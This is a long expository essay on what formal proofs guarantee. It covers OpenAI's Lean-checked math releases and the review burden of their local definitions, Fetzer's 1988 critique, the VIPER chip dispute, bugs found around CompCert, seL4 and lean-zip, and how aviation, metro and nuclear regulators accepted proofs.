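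The right reader is hard to find, because the statement files for 38 theorems contain 218 local definitions, written specifically for those files. Unlike Mathlib's definitions, these haven't had many users who might have noticed a mistake; they have had none. The Connes file has 22, including property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra. A file about a problem in lattice cryptography defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP, so its hardness result has the intended meaning only if those definitions are right. Two other files needed just three definitions each. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but they don't count how many of the 218 had a counterpart in Mathlib.

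Whoever reviews the Connes file therefore has to know von Neumann algebras, read Lean fluently, and be willing to spend days on another organization's claim. OpenAI's metadata lists the review status of the whole release as "agent-reviewed". This means that OpenAI named no human who had read the statements, though, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, it doesn't prove that no human did.

### What two cases can show

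Kallel and El Louadi conclude from the two cases that machine checking moves the burden of verification without reducing it. A referee who works through a proof line by line will almost always notice whether the theorem makes sense. When a kernel checks the lines instead, that check is lost unless someone does it separately. The Connes dispute shows that even a correct Lean proof may not end an argument.

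The comparison can't show that the Lean proof caused the trouble, because too much else differed. In May there was one result, which a schoolchild can understand, and experts had seen the proof in advance. In August there were ten results, and the one compared here takes specialist knowledge even to state. An early critic also made a confident and probably mistaken claim. Both cases come from one company, and Kallel and El Louadi chose them because they were well documented, not because they were typical.

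Other results from August fared better. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, two papers had built new examples on OpenAI's non-sofic groups within weeks. Those groups had settled a central question in group theory. Another paper strengthened the cryptographic result. A stronger theorem implies the weaker one if their definitions agree, so this paper is good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion.

Mathematicians also gave the Lean proofs some weight without reading them. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that the proof extending his 2016 theorem was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", but said he would need time to digest it. Human readers can also make mistakes when they check a proof. Sienicki and Sienicki at first thought they had found an error in the same proof, because a lemma appeared to require a high chance of success where it should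 have required a high chance of failure. The manuscript used a bar over a symbol to mean "failure", but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so they had checked a different formula from the one in the manuscript. They withdrew the objection.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that the company advertises. The advertised achievement was also disputed in August. OpenAI first announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes mathematicians who objected that two of the most exciting results relied on recent work without proper credit. A kernel cannot check whether earlier work was properly credited. OpenAI changed the wording and said it took responsibility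 for the correctness of the results.

### 722 manuscripts

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Nagashima's *ProofStudio* (2026), the error invalidated one argument that two other proofs depended on.

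Accounts differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. DeMillo and Lipton give 162 of 722 papers, or 22%. Three days after the release, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* put the share at 42% of the papers. That figure is probably the share of problems, since 162 is about 43% of the 377 claimed proofs that Quanta reports. Either way, more than half of the problems had no machine-checked solution at that point.

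People had to read the machine-checked proofs too. A handful of the Lean statements had technical faults, which were easy to fix. Johan Commelin, who led the Liquid Tensor Experiment and now directs the initiative that maintains Mathlib, told Quanta that some formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them, though he had not confirmed this himself.

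Even when a Lean theorem states what was meant, proving it in Lean doesn't show that the written proof is valid. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. It multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds one, and concludes that the result is prime because nothing from 2 to N divides it. But when N is 5, the result is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can prove Euclid's theorem in many ways, but none of them makes this step valid. Comparing a formal proof with a written one is also hard work. DeDeo and Duede counted 17 labelled results in one recent paper and at least 910 declarations in its Lean version.

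Mathematicians disagreed about the value of the October release. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, said it clearly included major advances. Daniel Litt, who had helped digest the unit distance proof, suggested treating the papers as something like "raw data". Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to count as proofs, so he couldn't point to a specific flaw in them. An algebraic topologist told Quanta that mathematicians now had to check "all this garbage" or concede that OpenAI had proved the conjectures.

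The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians that includes Scholze, called for a boycott of OpenAI, and Terence Tao reposted the statement on his blog. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao himself worries that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" the subject, because people lose interest in finding a more illuminating way to reach a result that a machine already has. He also thinks that traditional mathematics put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, another of the unit distance authors, announced changes to his Erdős problems website to draw more attention to why results are true and to stop it serving as a scoreboard.

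Better formal statements would answer only some of these complaints. A faithful Lean proof would have helped Dafermos decide whether to believe a theorem, but it would not address Tao's concern and might make it worse by removing a reason to read.

### New rules

Technical practice has developed fastest. The August release had no unproved steps, used only Lean's three standard axioms, and came with settings for Comparator and a second kernel. But Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement file matches Connes's conjecture.

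Kallel and El Louadi propose four levels of assurance for a claim. The first requires only that a kernel has accepted the proof. The second requires separate statement files. At the third, a named expert has audited the statement, and at the fourth, someone has also argued in print that the statement matches the original question. They place the August release at the second level and the unit distance result, in effect, at the fourth. They also want companies to disclose how many problems they attempted and abandoned, who reviewed each statement, and which definitions are local. Institutions could use the number of failed attempts to estimate how many claims are coming.

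Projects already have a standard file format for recording who checked what. Kallel and El Louadi think journals that accept formalized results should go further and require an expert to certify the statement. The written explanations published with Axiom's proofs help readers but don't necessarily include a review of the Lean definitions. The Leiden Declaration, which a working group published in June 2026, asks more generally for disclosure, human responsibility and results that others can verify.

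The preprint server arXiv has capped how many papers each person may submit. The cap gives moderators some relief, but it doesn't add readers. OpenAI also didn't need arXiv in October, because it used GitHub.

### Are there enough readers?

Suppose, for illustration, that each branch of mathematics has 20 specialists who can also read Lean, that each gives two days a month to reviewing, and that a careful review of one statement takes four days. Each branch can then review 20 × 2 / 4 = 10 statements a month. The October release covered 372 problems in 17 branches, or about 22 per branch, so reviewing them would take a little over two months. That would be tolerable once, but if a release of that size came every month, each branch would fall behind by another 12 problems each time. This also assumes that every problem has a Lean proof. Where there is none, someone has to check the entire argument,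 which usually takes far longer than four days.

For the same reason, the total work of verifying a claim probably does fall, contrary to what Kallel and El Louadi say. Their own measurements suggest that reviewing 223 lines and 22 definitions is much less work than refereeing a long proof. But the number of claims has outgrown the supply of readers.

The new rules mostly organize the work of reading formal statements and do little to provide people to do it. Shared definitions would help more. Every local definition needs a new review, but once specialists have agreed on a definition of property (T) and put it in Mathlib, nobody has to check it again for the next paper.

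AI systems can do some of the reading as well. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which builds on OpenAI's October manuscripts, used AI models, usually from a different developer, that hadn't seen the proofs. These models first tried to refute each result, then audited its proof line by line. Models also read OpenAI's Lean code to determine exactly what it formalizes. Such a review is cheap enough to run on every release. Using another company's model makes it less likely that author and reviewer share a misreading, though models that learned from the same papers may still share some.

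People who use AI to formalize mathematics seem to need some expertise of their own. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people mathematical problems to formalize, half of the problems with AI tools. The tools raised the chance of getting both statement and proof right by about 30 percentage points. But the participant who relied on AI most heavily had little experience of Lean or mathematics, and got only one of six problems right. The study is very small. It also used tools from late 2025, and today's models would presumably do better, but a novice would still have trouble telling when they were wrong.

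Specialists also have little reason to volunteer. They may learn a technique by working through a new proof, but by reviewing a statement file they learn at most that a company has defined familiar things correctly. Kallel and El Louadi want the reviewer's job to have a name and earn credit, and want institutions to pay for it where they can.

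## From a proof to a working machine

A machine can misbehave even when the proof is valid and its statement is faithful, because the proof is about a mathematical description and the machine is a physical object. In *Program verification*, James Fetzer (1988) argued that no proof can guarantee, even in theory, how a program will perform. Kallel and El Louadi later applied his reasoning to formal statements.

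### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer was attacking a view he found in the work of Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification. Hoare had written in 1969 that people can in principle use a program's text to discover all the consequences of running it, "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

Fetzer separates algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as a method for sorting a list, and people can prove things about it as they prove things about triangles. A program, in his sense, makes a physical computer do something. Whether the computer will do it is a question of cause and effect, which people answer from experience. Experience can provide plenty of evidence but never certainty, so even a conclusive proof about the algorithm can't guarantee what the computer will do.

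A proof that a sorting program meets `CorrectSort` shows that the output will be in order if the computer carries out every instruction as described. It doesn't show that the computer will do so, and a memory chip could later wear out and cause an error.

Fetzer concluded that researchers had little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee reliability where no guarantee was possible.

### Angry letters and concessions

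Fetzer's article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had published De Millo, Lipton and Perlis. In March 1989 the journal printed *Editorial Process Verification*, a reply in which ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer cited nobody who had claimed an absolute guarantee, and that he seemed unaware of a large body of work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. They also blamed the editors for publishing the article. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, answered that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed it and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

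Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots, but he admitted that one of his sentences, about programs in assembly language, might be "literally false". He also denied having called verification useless. His point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, and he said his article left open the merits of verification that doesn't aim at certainty.

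The defenders also made concessions. Three of them, Bevier, Smith and Young, wrote that the goal was to make highly accurate predictions about programs running on computers, a scientific goal rather than a mathematical one. They thought the difference between a physical logic gate and the function that describes it was too small to matter. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the editor had asked to put the dispute in perspective, accused the field of overselling itself. In their view, nobody can ever prove that a program will execute correctly, and a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

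Fetzer's critics were partly right that he had attacked a straw man. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment", which people left out when quoting it. In a later essay Hoare called computers mathematical machines, then added that all the actual evidence was against this. But the ten letter-writers were wrong to treat Fetzer's point as harmless or obvious, because a company was then selling a microprocessor as proved correct.

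### Models and machines

The logician Jon Barwise replied to Fetzer later that year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He agreed that the theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer, but pointed out that this is true of all applied mathematics. An astronomer who calculates a satellite's orbit can't prove that the equations fit the real satellite either, and nobody concludes that the calculation is pointless. People can have very good evidence that a model fits, and Barwise thought the models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and understand them fairly well.

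He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of treating a model as the thing it describes. He sided on this point with Fetzer, who distinguished the two more clearly than his opponents did.

The mathematical model behind a proof often differs from the real machine in its arithmetic. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, cites a compound-interest problem to which four types of calculator gave four different answers, ranging from $293,539.16 to $334,858.18. The calculators stored a limited number of digits and rounded in different ways. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic could have been valid and still have described none of them. One remedy is to include the rounding in the model. This became much easier in 1985, when a committee of manufacturers' engineers and some academics finished a common standard for computer arithmetic after eight years of negotiation. One model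 can now cover every machine that follows the standard.

Thirty years later, Peter Ladkin offered a refutation in a few lines, in a mailing-list post called *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019). If a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that a real program running on real hardware meets it. This shows that "impossible" was too strong. But the proof needs no information about the machine because such a specification rules nothing out. Proving that a program meets a specification that forbids some behaviour requires an assumption about the hardware, so Fetzer's point still applies there.

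Fetzer was therefore right that a proof can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but that doesn't justify his pessimism. A proof's practical value depends on how often, and where, the machine behaves differently from the model.

### The "mathematically perfect chip"

Both sides in the 1989 letters had cited Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge. The ten letter-writers recommended her latest report on a microprocessor called VIPER as a current technical reference. Fetzer praised a forthcoming paper in which she explained why people should be careful about calling VIPER verified. He found it sensitive to his concerns, although she was one of three Cambridge researchers who rejected his analysis in the same issue.

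Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, for uses in which a computer failure could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. John Cullyer led a team of three at the ministry's radar laboratory in Malvern. They kept the design very simple and made the chip stop whenever it detected an error. They also planned a chain of proofs connecting four descriptions of it:

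- **Level A** specifies what each instruction does to the memory and registers.
- **Level B** breaks each instruction into a sequence of steps.
- **Level C** describes the chip's main components and how they connect.
- **Level D** is the full design in logic gates, from which manufacturers produce the chip.

In its main paper, the team stated that formal methods had been used to prove that the gates conform to the specification, but made clear that part of the chain was unfinished. The press left out that caveat. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", and *The Engineer* reported that it had been mathematically proved free of design faults. In 1988 a small company, Charter Technologies, licensed VIPER's software tools from the ministry. In an advertisement that year, the company's managing director, Digby Dyke, promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification.

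### What Cohn had proved

Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* and Brock and Hunt's outside review for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), largely agree about the state of each link.

Cullyer first connected levels A and B with a proof on paper, which took him three weeks. Cohn spent six months redoing it with a proof assistant called HOL. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reports the finished proof, which took more than a million steps. She found that the paper proof had been wrong, because level B contained errors. One made the processor check whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The actual chips didn't have this fault, because the manufacturers had worked from other documents.

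Cohn warned that this proof didn't ensure very much. The same expression represents VIPER's arithmetic unit at both levels, and the proof doesn't depend on what that expression computes, so it would also have succeeded for a chip that couldn't add.

She then tried to connect level A directly to level C, where the arithmetic does matter. The designers had supplied level C partly as a diagram, so she had to translate it into logic, with some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, so the results she deduced looked plausible but described a different chip from the one designed. She noticed the mistake only later, while looking through the description unsystematically. After more than seven million steps she had worked out what level C does for every type of instruction. But she never finished proving that this matches level A, because resources were limited and nobody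 had yet formalized the necessary theorems about strings of bits.

Nobody had a formal proof for the last link, from level C to the gates. The Malvern team had used a kind of simulation they called "intelligent exhaustion". For example, a 32-input AND gate outputs 1 only when every input is 1. Testing every combination of inputs would take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, tests. But if any input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the others are. So 32 tests, each with one input set to 0 and the rest marked "unknown", cover every combination except all 1s, and a 33rd test covers that one.

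The method is sound if the tests cover every case. The team ran more than 6,000 test patterns on VIPER, but Brock and Hunt found no proof that they did. Arithmetic was a bigger problem because every input can affect the result. Checking the final carry of an adder for n-bit numbers takes about 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits but about 17 billion for 32. The team therefore tested the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices worked together.

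Level A also had gaps, so even a complete chain would have proved less than buyers might think. It didn't cover resets or memory timeouts, which were among the chip's safety features. It never connected VIPER's 32-bit words with positive and negative whole numbers, so a programmer couldn't have used it to prove that the ADD instruction adds.

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been simulated extensively and checked informally, but not formally verified. They worked for Computational Logic, a Texas firm that had its own verified processor, and they compared VIPER with that processor throughout. They were hardly neutral, but Cullyer didn't dispute their findings. MacKenzie reports that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft.

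In his foreword to the published review, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, granted Fetzer's point that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device. But this didn't answer the main criticism. The gap Fetzer described lies below level D, between the gate design and the silicon. The links that failed in VIPER's case were between formal descriptions, where a proof was possible but nobody had completed it. Kershaw's team had taken the physical gap seriously. They built versions of the chip that could run in pairs and check each other, and paid for a second, independent gate design.

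### Why no court ruled on proof

By late 1989 VIPER was selling badly, for reasons that had little to do with its proof. Many customers found it too simple and slow, and preferred familiar processors with known bugs to a new chip with new software. It was adopted for one defence project and for a system controlling signals at Australian railway crossings.

Charter had put much of its limited capital into VIPER. In January 1991 it sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry fought the case. Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, and the suit was withdrawn by June 5, 1991, according to an email in Hamilton's (2002) bibliography, *Unrefined Sources and Materials on Trustworthy Computing*. So no judge had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof, a question that MacKenzie and two colleagues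 had predicted in 1987 might soon reach a court.

The lawsuit was about whether the evidence for the VIPER chip amounted to a proof. Nobody had found a bug in the chip. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, argued that if only fully formal derivations count, then most of mathematics is unproven. He said the social processes of mathematics were good enough for mathematicians and good enough for him. Thomas was defending VIPER with the same observation that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had used to attack program verification.

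He was right about mathematics, but his argument gives VIPER little support. Cohn says the designers themselves had understood verification to mean complete, formal proof in a well-understood logic. The informal links wouldn't have satisfied a mathematics referee either, because nobody had written down an argument that the 6,000 test patterns were enough.

The ministry settled the question for its own suppliers in April 1991 with a standard that distinguishes "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous Argument" and prefers the first. MacKenzie (1996) argues in *Proof and the computer* that commerce and regulation create an unintended temptation to claim certainty, and that people in the field must resist it.

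### Bugs around verified software

VIPER's promoters advertised a proof that they didn't have. Later systems came with finished proofs, and researchers have looked for faults in them.

The clearest comparison comes from Csmith, whose random tests found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, which contains the optimizing stages that rewrite a program to make it faster. The same tests found bugs in the optimizing stages of ordinary compilers and in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time.

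Csmith also exposed a fault at the other end of CompCert, where it generates instructions for the processor. For programs that needed a lot of working memory, CompCert produced PowerPC instructions containing numbers such as −44,432. The instruction has 16 bits for this number, so it can't go below −32,768. CompCert's formal model of the processor left out this limit, so the proof was correct, but for a processor slightly different from the real one. The next tool rejected the instructions, so the fault did no harm.

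In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues did a similar study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers have to agree on shared data. Such software is hard to get right because messages can arrive late or in the wrong order and any machine can crash. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong answers. None was in the verified protocols, which handle the hard part. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk. One of these could lose data if a server crashed while updating its saved state. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification.

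### seL4's list of assumptions

One way to avoid VIPER's trouble is to publish what the proof leaves out. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, did this when they completed a machine-checked proof of its 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. (This is a kernel in a different sense from the kernel of a proof assistant. It controls which programs can use the processor and memory.) They proved that the C code does what its specification requires, provided that the following are correct:

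- the compiler that translates the C code into machine instructions
- about 600 lines of code written directly in assembly language
- the code that starts the system up
- the management of caches, the small fast memories inside a processor
- the hardware itself

The project adds that devices able to write directly to memory must be switched off or trusted, because they could bypass the kernel and overwrite it. The functional proof also doesn't cover information leaks through timing.

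Researchers can work on removing items from a list like this. They later removed the compiler for some processors by proving that the compiled machine code matches the C code. The hardware has to stay on the list, for the reason Fetzer gave.

The press coverage was also more careful this time. The Engineer's *safer software* described a way to prove that critical software is "free of a large class of errors". Twenty years earlier, the same magazine had said that VIPER was free of design faults.

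### A proved program in Lean

In 2026 AI agents tried both proving a program correct and attacking it. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems concerns any data smaller than a gigabyte, and can be written as

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, April 2026) describes using a Claude agent to test the code over a weekend. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was supposed to have no bugs and give up. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to make it fail. They found two bugs in about 19 hours and 105 million runs.

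One was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the header of a ZIP file. The parser uses whatever size the header gives without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file lists a size of several exabytes, the program tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser. The round-trip theorem doesn't rule out this crash, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not a file an attacker made.

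The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime asks for n + 24, since it needs 24 for bookkeeping. The processor holds such numbers in 64 bits, so the largest is 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims that size, the sum is

2⁶⁴ − 1 + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime sets aside 23 bytes, and the program can then write far more than that into them, over whatever is stored next door. Attackers can often exploit such a *buffer overflow*. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was on its way when Gopinathan updated the post. It is the same mismatch that separates `CorrectSort`'s unlimited numbers from a real processor's.

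Some readers on Hacker News complained that the post's title implies a flaw in the proof. They were right that the theorem still stands, but people who use a compression program run the parser and the runtime along with the proved part, and a crash in any of them stops the program.

Gopinathan calls the lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code the remarkable result and credits verification for it. That seems to give the proofs too much credit. Lean, like many modern languages, prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs, and the agent's own report attributed the result largely to Lean's type system. The parser had no buffer overflow of its own either, although nothing had been proved about it. Fuzzers that look for crashes would also tend to miss a program that returned the wrong data without crashing, which is the fault the round-trip theorem rules out. CompCert provides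 better evidence for verification, because the same tests used on it found wrong results in comparable code without proofs.

### Which faults remain

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it claims, but that the proof doesn't establish. In the CompCert, distributed-systems and lean-zip studies, every bug the testers found was in the trusted base or in neighbouring code that nobody had tried to prove correct. Proofs seem to have removed the errors that are hardest to find by testing, such as an optimization that is wrong only for rare programs or a protocol that fails only when messages arrive in an unlucky order. Many of the remaining bugs were ordinary, like a missing size check or a careless write to disk, and conventional testing is good at finding those once people know where to look.

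These were only a few systems, mostly small ones with unusually careful developers. It is still striking that testers found no bugs in the proved parts, since they had every incentive to find one. Fetzer's critique has been a rather good guide to where verified software breaks, although Richard Clayton, a security researcher, wrote in Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* (2002) that it reminded him of "philosophers dancing on pinheads". The CompCert instruction and the Lean runtime bug both came from a difference between the mathematical description and what the computer actually does.

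A tester could recognize every fault in these studies, because the software crashed or gave a plainly wrong answer. But Barwise thought that many bugs in finished programs occur when the program does exactly what its designers specified, but the designers failed to foresee some situation or something users would try to do. To rule those out, a proof would also need a model of the users, and Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. The model would have to include what users believe about the system, what they want from it, and whether they can handle a mouse quickly.

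## How regulators have accepted proofs in aircraft, railways, reactors and voting

Proofs and tests find different faults, so a regulator who receives a proof has to decide which tests it can replace. *Certification credit* is a regulator's agreement that a proof may replace some other required evidence, usually tests. Officials were relying on proofs about reactor and railway software in the 1990s, but detailed rules for aircraft came only in 2011.

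### Aircraft

Companies that write software for airliners normally follow a standard called DO-178, which regulators accept as a way of complying with safety law. It has five levels, from A to E, depending on how much harm a failure could do. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes the top level, A, as "everyone dies". Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and most of the work is checking. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reports that verification had reached about 70% of the cost of developing such software at Airbus.

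Engineers begin with high-level requirements for aircraft software, break them into low-level requirements for single functions, write the source code, and compile it into machine instructions. They then test the instructions against both sets of requirements. Until 2011 a company could offer a proof instead of some of these tests, but nobody had said what would make one acceptable. One user complained to the standards bodies that there was "no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project" (quoted in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, 2011).

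The current version, DO-178C, came with a supplement, DO-333, that addresses this complaint. A proof may now replace tests of whether code meets its requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the conditions as they stood in draft. The notation must have an exact meaning. The method must be *sound*, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The company must justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If the proof is about source code, the company must also show that the compiler preserved the proved properties. Some testing of the finished program is still required.

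Testers normally have to check that their tests have run every part of the code. If some part never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. This measurement makes no sense for a proof, which covers every input at once, but without it a missing requirement could go unnoticed. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list four things that a company must do instead:

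- prove each requirement completely and justify the assumptions
- show that the requirements specify an output for every input
- show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on
- look for code that serves no requirement, by review and not by proof

A small function from an Airbus program illustrates the second item. It reports whether a data transfer has finished, using one hardware bit for "busy" and one for "error". It must report "busy" if the busy bit is on, an error if only the error bit is on, and success if both are off. Each of the four combinations of bits falls under exactly one of these rules. If an engineer had forgotten the error rule, a tool would find a combination with no required output. But the tool wouldn't detect the lack of a requirement for a transfer that stays busy forever, so people have to look for that kind of omission themselves.

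Airbus received certification credit for proofs before DO-333 existed. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report that Airbus had used *unit proof* since 2002, which means proving, rather than testing, that each function meets its low-level requirements. Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept this as an alternative method, and then used it for parts of the software on the A380, A400M and A350.

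Airbus engineers later began choosing between proof and testing for each function. Brahmi and colleagues estimate that proof can handle about 90% of the code, and that about 90% of the proofs are automatic once an engineer has supplied some facts about the loops. Airbus was also starting to use CompCert, a verified compiler, so that proofs about source code would carry over to the machine instructions. It still tested the assembled software because the high-level requirements were in ordinary language. The company had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% but hadn't managed it. The engineers were confident of reaching 50%, but that was a prediction about their own system, which had been used on only two projects.

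Much of the saving comes from reusing an analysis on later releases. At Dassault, which makes business jets, setting up one such analysis took an expert about a month, the same as the manual check it replaced. The analysis therefore saved no time on the first release but about a month on each later one.

### How good a proof tool has to be

If a company uses a tool to skip a required activity, it has to *qualify* the tool by showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the activity. A code generator could put an error into the flight software, so at level A its makers must do nearly as much work on it as on the flight software itself. A proof tool can only miss an error, so it usually needs just the lowest level of qualification, even for level A software. At that level, the company only has to run tests showing that the tool does what its users need. For the most critical software,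 the tool needs the next level up if the company also uses the proof to justify dropping another activity.

Cofer points out that DO-333 requires much less than researchers imagine. A company must show that the *method* is sound, typically by citing peer-reviewed papers. Tool qualification covers whether the program carries out the method correctly. The Lean bugs of 2026 were mistakes in implementing a sound logic, so good papers about that logic would have met the first requirement, and ordinary test cases might well have missed the bugs.

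This is less alarming than it sounds, because the tests that a proof replaces also miss faults, and an Airbus engineer isn't trying to fool the tool. The rules would be much too weak if whoever produced the proof were trying to fool it.

*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) examines a stricter option, in which a tool would write out its proof for a small separate checker, and a company would qualify the checker instead of the tool. This is de Bruijn's criterion applied to aircraft certification. Cofer also says that two independent tools that checked each other's answers would "probably" still need qualifying.

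Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B came out in 1992. They limited the claim to implementation because requirements can be wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an anti-stall system pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. Quartz reported that no redundant system stopped the software from forcing the plane into a dive, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had raised no major objections during development. The software did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that it met its requirements could have succeeded.

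### Paris metro line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, began using formal methods when computers took over safety functions from older electronics and relays, according to the timeline in Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017). Engineers can design a relay to stop the train when it breaks, but a program has no such natural way to fail safely. Line 14, the city's first driverless line, opened in 1998 with no driver to brake if the software made a mistake.

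The manufacturer, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software with the *B method*. Engineers first describe in abstract terms what the software must do, then make the description more concrete in steps until a program can translate it into ordinary code. At each step a tool generates *proof obligations*, statements that must be true for the new version to be consistent with the previous one. Suppose the abstract version lets a train enter a section of track only if the section is free, and the next version records free sections as zeros in a list. One obligation would be that whenever the new version lets a train enter a section, that section is free as the abstract version defines it.

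Line 14 needed 27,800 of these proofs for 86,000 lines of code, according to a mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*. Tools found all but 8.1% of them without help. People had to guide the remaining 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months, or about 16 proofs per person per day at 20 working days a month. The engineers kept the number of proofs down by proving only the functions that mattered for safety.

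The software ran on a computer that could detect its own hardware faults, which covers part of the gap Fetzer described between a program and a physical machine. In a simplified version, the computer stores every number multiplied by 97, so 5 becomes 485 and 8 becomes 776. Adding these gives 1,261, which is 97 × 13. A random fault will usually produce a number that isn't a multiple of 97, so the computer can detect the fault and the train can stop.

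RATP was the customer and promoted the B method, but it didn't rely on the manufacturer's proofs alone. Boulanger and Gallardo describe how RATP's own team listed properties the software had to satisfy and turned them into tests of the final program. When RATP later automated line 1, it had the engineering firm CLEARSY take a "second look" at another company's models and code.

The tool's makers say that nobody found a bug in line 14's software after the proofs were complete, in testing or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says that the software still keeps the line safe. CLEARSY sells the tool, so it is not neutral, but it quotes an RATP official who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". The word "almost" suggests that something needed fixing, though perhaps not in the proved part. Even so, no serious failure of the proved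 software seems to have been reported in more than 25 years.

### The Darlington reactors

A Canadian regulator asked for a mathematical argument about the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario after the software was finished. The station has two independent systems for shutting down a reactor, and they were the first in Canada to determine entirely in software when to do so. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* reports that they contain 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal.

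Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe what followed. The plant's owner, Ontario Hydro, had tested the software rigorously, but the requirements documents lacked detail. The regulator, which had no experience of judging such a system, asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice, and he proposed an inspection based on tables. The developers wrote tables that set out exactly what the software should do. A team of analysts worked through the code and made a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. A different team then compared the two sets of tables.

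Here is an invented table for a pressure limit:

| Pressure reading p | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 100 | on |
| 95 < p < 100 | same as before |
| p ≤ 95 | off |

Suppose a programmer wrote "greater than 100" where the first row has "at least 100". The table made from the code would put a reading of exactly 100 in the middle row. Anyone comparing the tables would see the difference, but a tester would find it only by trying exactly 100 while the signal was off. The analysts then had to decide whether each difference would change how the system behaved.

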